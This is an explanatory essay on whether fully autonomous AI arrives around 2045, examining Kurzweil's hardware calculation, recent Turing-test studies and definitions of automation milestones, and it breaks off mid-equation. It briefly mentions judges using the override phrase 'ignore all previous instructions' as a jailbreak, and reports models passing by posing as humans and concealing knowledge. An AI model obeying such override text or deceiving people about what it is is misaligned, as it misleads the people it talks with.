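# Will fully autonomous AI arrive around 2045, and would it come gradually or suddenly?

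## Where does the date 2045 come from, and what is it a date for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can already write software, pass professional exams and hold long conversations, but in most workplaces a person still sets the task and checks the result. Full autonomy is the point at which AI does a whole body of work with no human contribution. That work could be a single occupation, every job that people do at a computer, or the entire economy, and forecasts differ a lot depending on which one the forecaster means. Some forecasters expect full autonomy within a few years, and others don't expect it this century. Several of the best-known dates between these extremes are near 2045.

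Forecasts of this kind often start from a conversational test, which a machine passes by talking like a person. The most famous is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. The interval is the time between a machine passing such a test and full autonomy. If a machine passes in the 2020s, full autonomy in 2045 would mean an interval of about twenty years.

A forecast date is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The spread around it can be very wide, so someone with a median of 2050 can consistently worry about human-level AI arriving by 2030. In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, asked conference participants about human-level AI, and the wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* lists the answers. The middle estimate for a 50% chance was 2050, but the same people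 put the date for a 10% chance between 2015 and 2030, and the date for a 90% chance between 2100 and 2250.

The capability date, when an AI could do the work, can also be earlier than the deployment date, when it does the work. For example, an AI might be able to read every X-ray in a hospital for years before the hospital lets it do so without a radiologist.

Finally, an arrival date doesn't specify how fast the change comes. AI could take over work gradually for twenty years and finish in 2045, or it could have fairly weak effects until 2044 and then suddenly do nearly everything. The arrival date is the same in both cases, but people would need to prepare quite differently for each.

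### Different events with the same date

The best-known source of the date is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that a "singularity" would follow in 2045. He uses the word to mean a transformation of human intelligence so large that people today can't picture life after it.

Ege Erdil picked the same year for something much more concrete, the full automation of remote work. In the podcast interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu when they expected an AI that could replace a remote worker. The two had worked on forecasting at Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, and then founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Erdil said maybe around 2045 for an AI that could do literally everything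 a person can do remotely. Besiroglu was somewhat more optimistic and took off five years, or 20%. They reached their dates by counting the capabilities that AI still lacks, without using the human brain's computing power.

Surveys also give dates, either for human-level machines or for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Among the older surveys in *Timeline of AI timelines*, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of such machines was 2040 in a survey from 2012–13 and 2059 in one from 2022. The date 2045 falls within the range of survey answers, but none of these surveys produced it.

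The shared year is weak evidence for anything, because the dates are for such different events. Erdil's date and the survey dates are about capability. Kurzweil's 2045 is at least partly about deployment, since it requires large numbers of people to connect their brains to computers. He also attaches no probability to it, so it's unclear whether it is a median.

They also differ on speed. Kurzweil expects a smooth exponential curve. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor and says that rates of change will not become infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu reject the idea of an "intelligence explosion" and expect AI that can do the work to arrive late, but they expect explosive economic growth once it does. The interview's subtitle refers to the economy doubling every year.

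### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil's date comes out of a calculation about hardware. The passage "Setting a Date for the Singularity" sits in his chapter on the computing capacity of the human brain, and the software of intelligence gets a separate chapter afterwards. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a research project on AI forecasting, reconstructs the steps with page references:

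1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world spends a trillion dollars ($10¹²) a year on computation by 2030, up from about $10¹¹ when he wrote.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so one year's purchases add up to 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.
4. All living human brains together also run at about 10²⁶ computations per second. Each year the world therefore buys roughly one humanity's worth of computing.
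5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ computations per second. A year's purchases are now a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and this is the singularity.

(For the early 2030s Kurzweil actually gives a range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹. The comparison with human brains uses the bottom of it.)

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil roughly estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. That gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain and 2 × 10²⁶ for ten billion brains. He argued that even large errors in these estimates would move the date by only a few years. That is true if computing gets cheaper as quickly as he expected, but if it gets cheaper more slowly, the same errors would move the date further.

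Yearly spending stays at a trillion dollars between steps 4 and 5, so the whole gain has to come from price-performance, the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Price-performance must rise by a factor of a billion, which is about 30 doublings (2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion), and the interval between the two steps is the time those doublings take. The calculation assumes that no scientific problems remain, and it adds no time for building things or persuading people to use them.

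From 2032 to 2045 is 156 months, so price-performance has to double about every five months to grow that much. Counting from 2029, the year of the Turing test, only lengthens the doubling time to a bit over six months.

### How fast does computing actually get cheaper?

Kurzweil expected very short doubling times because they had already been shrinking. In the 2001 essay, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His plot curved upward because computing per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

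His explanation is a feedback loop. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Those two assumptions give exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He then adds that spending on computers grows exponentially too, which makes knowledge accumulate faster and the doubling time shrink.

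The essay projects that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023 and ten billion brains' worth around 2049. That is 33 doublings in 26 years, or about one every nine months, so even this theory doesn't imply a doubling time as short as five months.

The doubling time seems to have lengthened since 2001. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil puts it at about sixteen months. He also writes that, after inflation, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Yearly doubling over the same period, about eighteen years, would have given a factor of about 260,000.

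Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports an even slower rate for the chips that matter most to AI. For each quarter since 2023, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the same number.

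The table applies each doubling time to the billionfold gain, and grants Kurzweil his starting point in 2032.

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Years for a billionfold gain | End year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2005 calculation, as AI Impacts reconstructs it | 5 months | 13 | 2045 |
| Milestones in the 2001 essay by Kurzweil | 9 months | 23 | 2055 |
| The 2024 book by Kurzweil | 16 months | 40 | 2072 |
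| AI chips sold since 2023, from Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 51 | 2083 |

The Epoch AI figure has weaknesses as a guide to the next half-century. It rests on twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips took over the market. The figure also uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. But a longer comparison on the same page gives about the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which first appears in the sales data in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 of 2016, or one doubling every 1.7 years. Kurzweil tracks the best machine available while Epoch AI tracks the average purchase, but this makes little difference. The best chip in the data gives about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, which is a couple of years of progress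 at that rate.

The 2032 starting point is itself optimistic. In a Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil put the latest point on his price-performance graph at 135 billion calculations per second for a dollar, or about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The graph in his book ends in 2023. Getting from there to 10¹⁷ takes nine or ten more doublings. At sixteen months each, that would happen around 2036, and the billionfold gain would only start then.

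Higher spending can't plausibly close the gap. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, much faster than price-performance improves, because buyers keep spending more. At that pace a billionfold gain would take about 23 years, but spending would have to grow by about 68% a year the whole time. A trillion dollars a year would grow to more than a hundred thousand trillion, about a thousand times what the world economy now produces.

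A new kind of hardware could still speed up the trend. In 2001 Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over when flat chips reached their limits. But for the calculation to work, such hardware would have to arrive within a few years and then sustain a five-month doubling time for more than a decade, and none of the measured trends comes close to that.

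### Why a billion?

Even if hardware had kept pace, the argument would still have a gap, as AI Impacts pointed out. The calculation doesn't explain why the early 2030s, when the world would buy as much computing power each year as all human brains combined, wouldn't already be profoundly disruptive. Kurzweil's answer is that this isn't yet a profound enough expansion of human intelligence, which restates the claim without supporting it. At the top of his range, 10²⁹, the machines bought in a single year of the early 2030s would have a thousand times the computing power of all human brains.

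AI Impacts allows that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but an upper bound doesn't determine a year. At Kurzweil's five-month pace, a thousandfold threshold gives about 2036 and a millionfold one about 2041. Epoch AI's much slower rate with a thousandfold threshold gives 2049, which is close to the original date of 2045. Quite different trends can therefore give a year in the 2040s if the threshold is chosen freely.

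AI Impacts also lists some smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares all existing brains with the hardware the world buys in a year, when he should compare them with all the hardware in use, though this probably matters little if machines last only a few years. He also infers that machines will be better overall because they have particular advantages, such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity, but those advantages don't imply that.

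Software is the bigger omission. Kurzweil himself calls hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. In 2005 he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he argued that it would be ready in time because brain scanning was improving exponentially. He said that resolution was doubling every year and databases of scans about every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. Exponential improvement alone could deliver the software in 2029 or in 2090, and AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil never converted these trends into a number of years or compared them with the pace of hardware.

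Very capable software did arrive, but in a way that was a bit awkward for both sides. Kurzweil now credits algorithmic innovations and big data for it, with large language models such as GPT-4 as a leading example. This supports his 2029 forecast, though the software came about differently from how he had argued it would. It does little to support 2045, because the calculation behind that date doesn't include software.

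### What Kurzweil has kept since

The 2024 book keeps both dates. Kurzweil writes that long-term trends still point to a singularity around 2045 and that progress has kept to schedule. In the Science Friday interview that June, he said of 2045, "I'm sticking with that prediction," and thought AI might well pass the Turing test before 2029. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he said 2029 was starting to look conservative for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.

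The predicted size of the transformation has changed, however. In *The Future Brain*, a WNYC Studios radio interview, Kurzweil spoke of multiplying the intelligence of the whole human–machine civilization a billionfold by 2045. In the 2024 book, he predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by the same year. These may not be exactly the same quantity, but if the multiplier can fall by a factor of a hundred or more while the date stays the same, the date no longer depends on the calculation that originally produced it.

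More recent statements add little. A Hungarian news item from September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), reported that he still held to 2029 and 2045, but it drew heavily on the 2024 book. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), from November, quotes him on merging brains with AI but gives no date.

Kurzweil's track record doesn't settle much either. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, notes that in 2010 he scored his own predictions at 86% accurate, and that some independent estimates were much lower. Even a good record of predicting near-term progress in computers would support his 2029 date more than his 2045 date.

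### A date for merging with machines

The event that Kurzweil expects in 2045 is a merger. In the 2024 book, people in the 2030s connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of each mind soon has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 it has millions of times. AI becomes "an extension of ourselves" and doesn't compete with people. The Fortune quotation runs along the same lines: machines are a way for humans to expand who they are. (Fortune also notes that he advises Subsense, a company working on brain–computer interfaces.)

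His own books define the singularity as a merger. The one exception is a single line in a magazine interview, where BBC Science Focus quotes him describing it as the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which does sound like autonomous machines.

Kurzweil is a poor authority for the claim that fully autonomous AI will arrive in 2045, because the nearest thing to it in his forecast comes sixteen years earlier. He told Science Friday that he had predicted both a computer passing the Turing test and AGI for 2029, and he described AGI as a computer that can do basically anything a human can. He expects the two together because he has in mind a demanding version of the test, with rules he agreed with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor for a bet. In his view, a machine that passes must already have human language and common sense, and will be far beyond the best humans in most fields.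 On that account, machines will be able to do all human work at almost the same time as they pass the test, and the years from 2029 to 2045 are for connecting them to people's brains.

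## Have the conversational tests been passed, and what does passing them show?

Kurzweil expects almost no time between machines passing the Turing test and full autonomy because he has a demanding test in mind. Machines have already passed an easier version, which is closer to the one Turing described.

Turing started from a party game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version of this imitation game, a machine and a person both claim to be human, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

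Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, distinguishes this prediction about progress from the test's pass mark, though people sometimes confuse the two. A machine could meet the forecast by fooling the interrogator in 30% of its games, whereas a machine that nobody can tell from a person should do so in about 50%.

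The forecast was too early. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) describes the programs that competed for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. Many relied on pre-written replies and lost track of longer conversations. Large language models changed this in the 2020s.

### The three-party test

The best evidence of a pass comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released their first results as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published the full paper in May 2026. They preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses before they collected the data.

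Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. This is harder for the machine than a two-party test, in which the interrogator chats with only one partner and compares it with a mental picture of a human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid workers from the recruitment platform Prolific, who took turns as interrogators and as human witnesses. They played 1,023 games against GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Attentive interrogators should easily tell ELIZA from a person, so it served as a check on the setup.

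In some games the model had a persona prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In others it had a plainer prompt, with background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human (the win rate).

| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 15 minutes |
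| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

GPT-4.5 beat the real person in 73% of games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. Comparing that 73% with GPT-4o's 21% is a bit misleading, because GPT-4o never had the persona prompt. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o, and the persona added another 37.

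Jones and Bergen settled on this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. They argue that using it doesn't undermine the result, since every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behavior into a model. That seems a fair defense of the pass, but the pass is less convincing as a step towards full autonomy, because people had to work out how the model should behave. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

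The rule for passing is also fairly lenient. A model passes if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%, which is easier with a small sample. LLaMa-3.1 passed with undergraduates after winning only 45% of its 108 games, but the same rate over about three times as many games would have been a fail. The GPT-4.5 result doesn't have this problem, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

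Turing's forecast for 2000, that a machine would fool judges at least 30% of the time, is an even weaker standard. Both leading models beat 30% overall without a persona, but ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came close, with 27% among the Prolific workers.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a machine passed a preregistered test in Finnish, although its researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell humans from machines. Machines did worse in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where people judging spoken dialogues told them from humans with 73% accuracy.

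### The wager between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the terms:

- A committee of three (one member for each side and one from the middle ground) picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
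- Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text, for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial, and a session has at least three trials.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

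The computer has to meet both of the last two conditions. The judges and foils can't use AI to help them.

The ranking rule is harder to satisfy than it looks. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the foils and ranked the four candidates at random, the computer would satisfy the rule in only 9 out of 16 trials on average, or about 56%. The published terms don't specify how many trials in a session it has to win. Over three trials, this computer would satisfy the rule at least once about 92% of the time, but all three times only about 18% of the time.

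No session appears to have taken place yet. The terms of the bet allow sessions before the final one in 2029, but whoever calls an early session must arrange its funding. Claims based on easier tests don't count. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed a test in 2014, Kurzweil looked at the program, found it lacking and didn't claim to have won. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

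Forecasters mostly think he will win. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet, and they gave an 85% chance of a pass before 2030. A separate Metaculus question asks when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The central forecast was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

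### Do short chats with untrained judges prove much?

In the five-minute games, each witness sent only about four messages. Rahimov and colleagues argue that such a brief exchange can't expose weaknesses in reasoning or long-term coherence. They also object that participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, took no quiz on the instructions, and earned nothing extra for a correct answer. Interrogators spotted ELIZA only about three-quarters of the time, which Rahimov and colleagues cite as evidence of a problem.

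In one study of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an off-the-shelf language model passed a simple version of the test but failed an enhanced one. In the simple version, participants chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI, and got a flat $0.50. In the enhanced version, participants first had to pass a quiz, and each tester then spent five minutes chatting with a person and an AI side by side. The tester and the human responder each earned another $0.50 if the tester correctly identified which was the person.

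This experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered. But the enhanced test still lasted only five minutes and used lay judges, so motivation and a direct comparison with a human are more likely explanations than extra time or expertise. Rahimov and colleagues also cite a test by Temtsin and colleagues without a time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. That model is older than GPT-4.5, so the result may reflect the model more than the lack of a time limit.

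Jones and Bergen ran the fifteen-minute experiment to address the complaint about length. They recruited 205 Prolific workers and made every game run for the full time, which nearly tripled the number of messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators still did no better than chance against either persona-prompted model, but they identified ELIZA 83% of the time.

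The extra time may have helped interrogators somewhat, though. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa-3.1's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones. That drop could be chance, but within the five-minute study interrogators were also more accurate against LLaMa-3.1 in longer games. Fifteen minutes split between two witnesses is still far less than the wager's two hours per candidate, and a conversation of a few dozen messages doesn't tell us much about one of several hundred.

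Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted the judges' accuracy. This is limited evidence that experts would do no better, because the judges rated their own knowledge and Jones and Bergen didn't recruit experts. The judges' tactics suggest that more skilled judges might do better. Small talk came up in 61% of games, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few of them did this. It's unclear whether these tactics helped or whether skilled judges happened to choose them. Judges with two hours and a reason to win would presumably try these tactics.

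The objection doesn't overturn the pass, since Turing himself wrote of average interrogators and five minutes, but it does undermine the claim that passing shows general ability. Interrogators most often based their verdicts on linguistic style and conversational flow. Some of the most accurate verdicts were about witnesses who lacked knowledge that an AI would have, so a model has to hide some of its knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness rather than directly measuring intelligence.

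According to *RogueAI* (2026), few researchers seem to regard success in casual versions of the Turing test as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. By contrast, a Nature article cited GPT-4.5's 73% Turing-test result in arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*. But the article puts Turing-test performance on the lowest of three levels of evidence, below achievements such as competition mathematics and complex programming, so its argument doesn't depend much on conversation.

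Jones and Bergen say the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person unnoticed. They infer that current models could do so in the parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations. Most jobs involve much more than that, so the pass supports only a fairly narrow conclusion about full autonomy.

### Why conversation came first

Language models learn to predict text, and people have written an enormous amount of it. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify a model. They attribute this to the many descriptions in the training data of things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. There is much less data on how a nurse lifts a patient or how a manager rescues a failing project over several months, because people rarely record such work in detail.

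Conversations in these tests are also short, and a system could be nearly flawless in a chat but unreliable on long tasks. If a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it gets through four messages without one about 96% of the time, but through a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because real mistakes aren't independent and a worker can often correct them.

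Many errors in a chat do no harm, and some help a machine pass as human. Interrogators took typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a real person. They also could not check what a witness claimed to have done that day, and the Kurzweil–Kapor wager explicitly let every candidate invent a life history. By contrast, an accountant who invents figures causes damage that someone else has to find and repair.

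A more general explanation is Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard, but it may need less machinery than we assume.

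The paradox fits the gap between conversation and physical work quite well, since language is also recent in evolutionary terms. It explains less about the order in which machines mastered mental skills. People find small talk effortless, yet computers took almost three decades after beating the world chess champion in 1997 to pass for human in a chat. The supply of text probably explains that timing better than evolution does.

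### When does the interval start?

The interval started in 2025 under the standard test, when Jones and Bergen released the GPT-4.5 result, but it hasn't started under the terms of the wager. The table shows the length of the interval for each starting date, assuming it ends with the full automation of remote work. The two later starting dates are the middle and the late end of the Metaculus forecast for a long, adversarial test similar to the one in the wager.

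| Full automation of remote work | Standard test, 2025 | Strict test passed in 2029 | Strict test passed in 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 5 years | 1 year | 3 years before the test |
| 2045 | 20 years | 16 years | 12 years |
| 2060 | 35 years | 31 years | 27 years |

If "decades later" means at least twenty years later, 2045 is just late enough counting from 2025, but too early counting from either of the other start dates. If a strict test is passed in 2029, the forecast would have to be 2049 or later to fit the claim.

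A harder test tends to shorten the interval between passing it and full autonomy because it requires more of the same abilities. In Kurzweil's view, the extreme case, a machine that passes can already do nearly everything. Full autonomy could even come before a pass, as in the 2030 row, because employers don't need an AI that can hide its abilities from three judges for two hours.

The 2025 start is more useful for comparing forecasts because we know the date. With the strict test, the interval runs between two uncertain dates, so a forecaster could lengthen or shorten it without changing their mind about when AI will be able to do the work.

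## What would count as full autonomy?

The end of the interval is harder to define than its start. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) warned that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Cotra works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

### Able, allowed, or choosing its own goals

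"Autonomous" can mean that an AI can do the work without help, that people let it act without asking them, or that it sets its own goals. An AI can be autonomous in one sense but not the others.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) suggests measuring an AI agent's autonomy by the minimum help it needs to reach a chosen success rate. An agent is a system that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. An evaluator gives the agent a task and first lets it work alone. If the agent falls short of the success rate, a person gradually increases the help until the agent reaches it.

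Their main scale, however, is about permission. They name its five levels after the role the user keeps, and illustrate each level with the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and runs the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes reports on demand |
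| 2 | Collaborator | The two agree on a plan and split the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks for advice and preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent interrupts only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example at a login screen |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only watch the logs or switch it off |

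The agent has the same model and tools at every level, so its developers choose the level. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day without supervision. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) has a similar scale, from "no AI" to "AI as an agent". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, better AI makes the higher levels possible but doesn't determine which one people should choose.

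Permission is therefore a poor guide to ability, since a careless company could already give an incapable agent level 5. The difference between the two also makes general claims about autonomy hard to interpret. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is surely true of agents that can do all tasks, but plenty of simple software already runs without anyone's approval.

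In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) worry specifically about the third sense, setting one's own goals. They use three levels from a 1990 paper by Bernard Zeigler. A level 1 system achieves its objectives, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight, which combines the third sense with the second.

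Forecasts of full autonomy are mostly about ability, which is largely separate from whether an AI chooses its own goals. An AI could do every job in an accounting firm and still take all its goals from the owners. Ability and goal-setting overlap somewhat because anyone who works alone for months has to choose intermediate goals, and in research this is a large part of the job. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has a level for AI that runs a whole research program within a field that people have chosen, and a higher one for AI that can identify the important problems itself.

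### Five milestones

The table lists the proposed milestones roughly from weaker to stronger. All the cases are hypothetical.

| Milestone | A case that meets it | A case that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full automation of AI research | The leading AI company fires its technical staff, and its progress slows by 15% | AI writes nearly all the company's code, but progress halves when the staff leave |
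| Full automation of remote work | AI can do every job that people could do from home, though no robot can clean a kitchen | AI matches experts on short sample tasks but loses its way in a job that lasts months |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply, but the law keeps them out of hospitals | Machines operate better than any surgeon, at ten times the cost |
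| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Engineers could build a better and cheaper machine for every occupation, but people still hold most jobs | The same is true for every occupation except electricians who rewire old houses |
| Self-sufficient AI | A plague kills everyone, and the machines keep running and expanding the mines, chip factories and power plants | AI could learn to do all of this, but people still run the power plants when the plague comes, and the grid fails |

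Cotra considers AI research fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls the number arbitrary. The definition covers only technical staff, so managers could still decide what the company works on.

Epoch AI defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Full automation of remote work means that AI can do all of this work, which makes up a large part of the economy but much less than half. Epoch AI used GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and it labeled about 34% of them remote. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs from home. Epoch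 AI suspects the results differ because that study was meant to identify work that could move home during a pandemic, when people accepted substitutes such as video appointments with doctors.

Good results on sample tasks don't meet this milestone. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. The *Remote Labor Index* from Mazeika, Teichmann and colleagues (2025) comes closer because it uses complete freelance projects that clients had paid for. Even a perfect score there would leave some doubt, since many jobs lack the brief and end date that a freelance project has.

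HLMI and FAOL add physical work and set a higher standard, since the machines must be better and cheaper than people. Self-sufficient AI comes last in the table because the mines, factories and robots have to exist and be in use, whereas HLMI and FAOL are only about what machines could do.

The milestones might not arrive in this order. Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that a researcher's job is messy and involves much more than writing code and reasoning about experiments, so automating AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. If he is right, AI would reach the first two milestones at about the same time. Self-sufficient AI could also come before HLMI or FAOL, because a population of machines wouldn't need hairdressers or primary school teachers and could survive with robots that are slower and more expensive than human workers.

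### Why HLMI and FAOL look almost equivalent

The terms high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) come from a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. HLMI requires that unaided machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL requires that, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions leave out work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and the survey's instructions for both tell respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

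An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task in a nurse's job better and more cheaply, including deciding what to do next and keeping the rest of the ward informed, it's hard to see what would be left for the nurse. HLMI should therefore imply FAOL, or at least come very shortly before it. It's less certain that FAOL implies HLMI, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation, but in that case HLMI would come after FAOL.

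The respondents put FAOL about seventy years after HLMI. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Also, before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then do the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking first about the jobs that are hardest to automate could easily lead people to give a later date for FAOL.

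Some respondents may also have read "task" narrowly, as something like translating a page, and assumed that a job also involves responsibility and context. That would explain part of the gap, but "every task" should include those too. The two descriptions probably refer to nearly the same event, with answers depending heavily on which one people see.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The 25% in Cotra's definition of automated AI research is one point on a longer scale, which she explains using farming. Farms have far more machinery than they did a thousand years ago, but if no human could do any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000.

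She defines three thresholds for any sector of the economy:

- Adequacy: removing all the people costs less than 100% of output, so the machines can produce at least something without them.
- Parity: removing the AI reduces output by more than removing the people does.
- Supremacy: removing the people increases output.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, even though the machines contribute enormously. If farmers had to give them up and work like medieval peasants, Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 190%, which looks odd only if we imagine that people and machines each produce their own share of the harvest. To be more precise, let $Y(H, M)$ be output with humans $H$ and machines $M$. The two losses are

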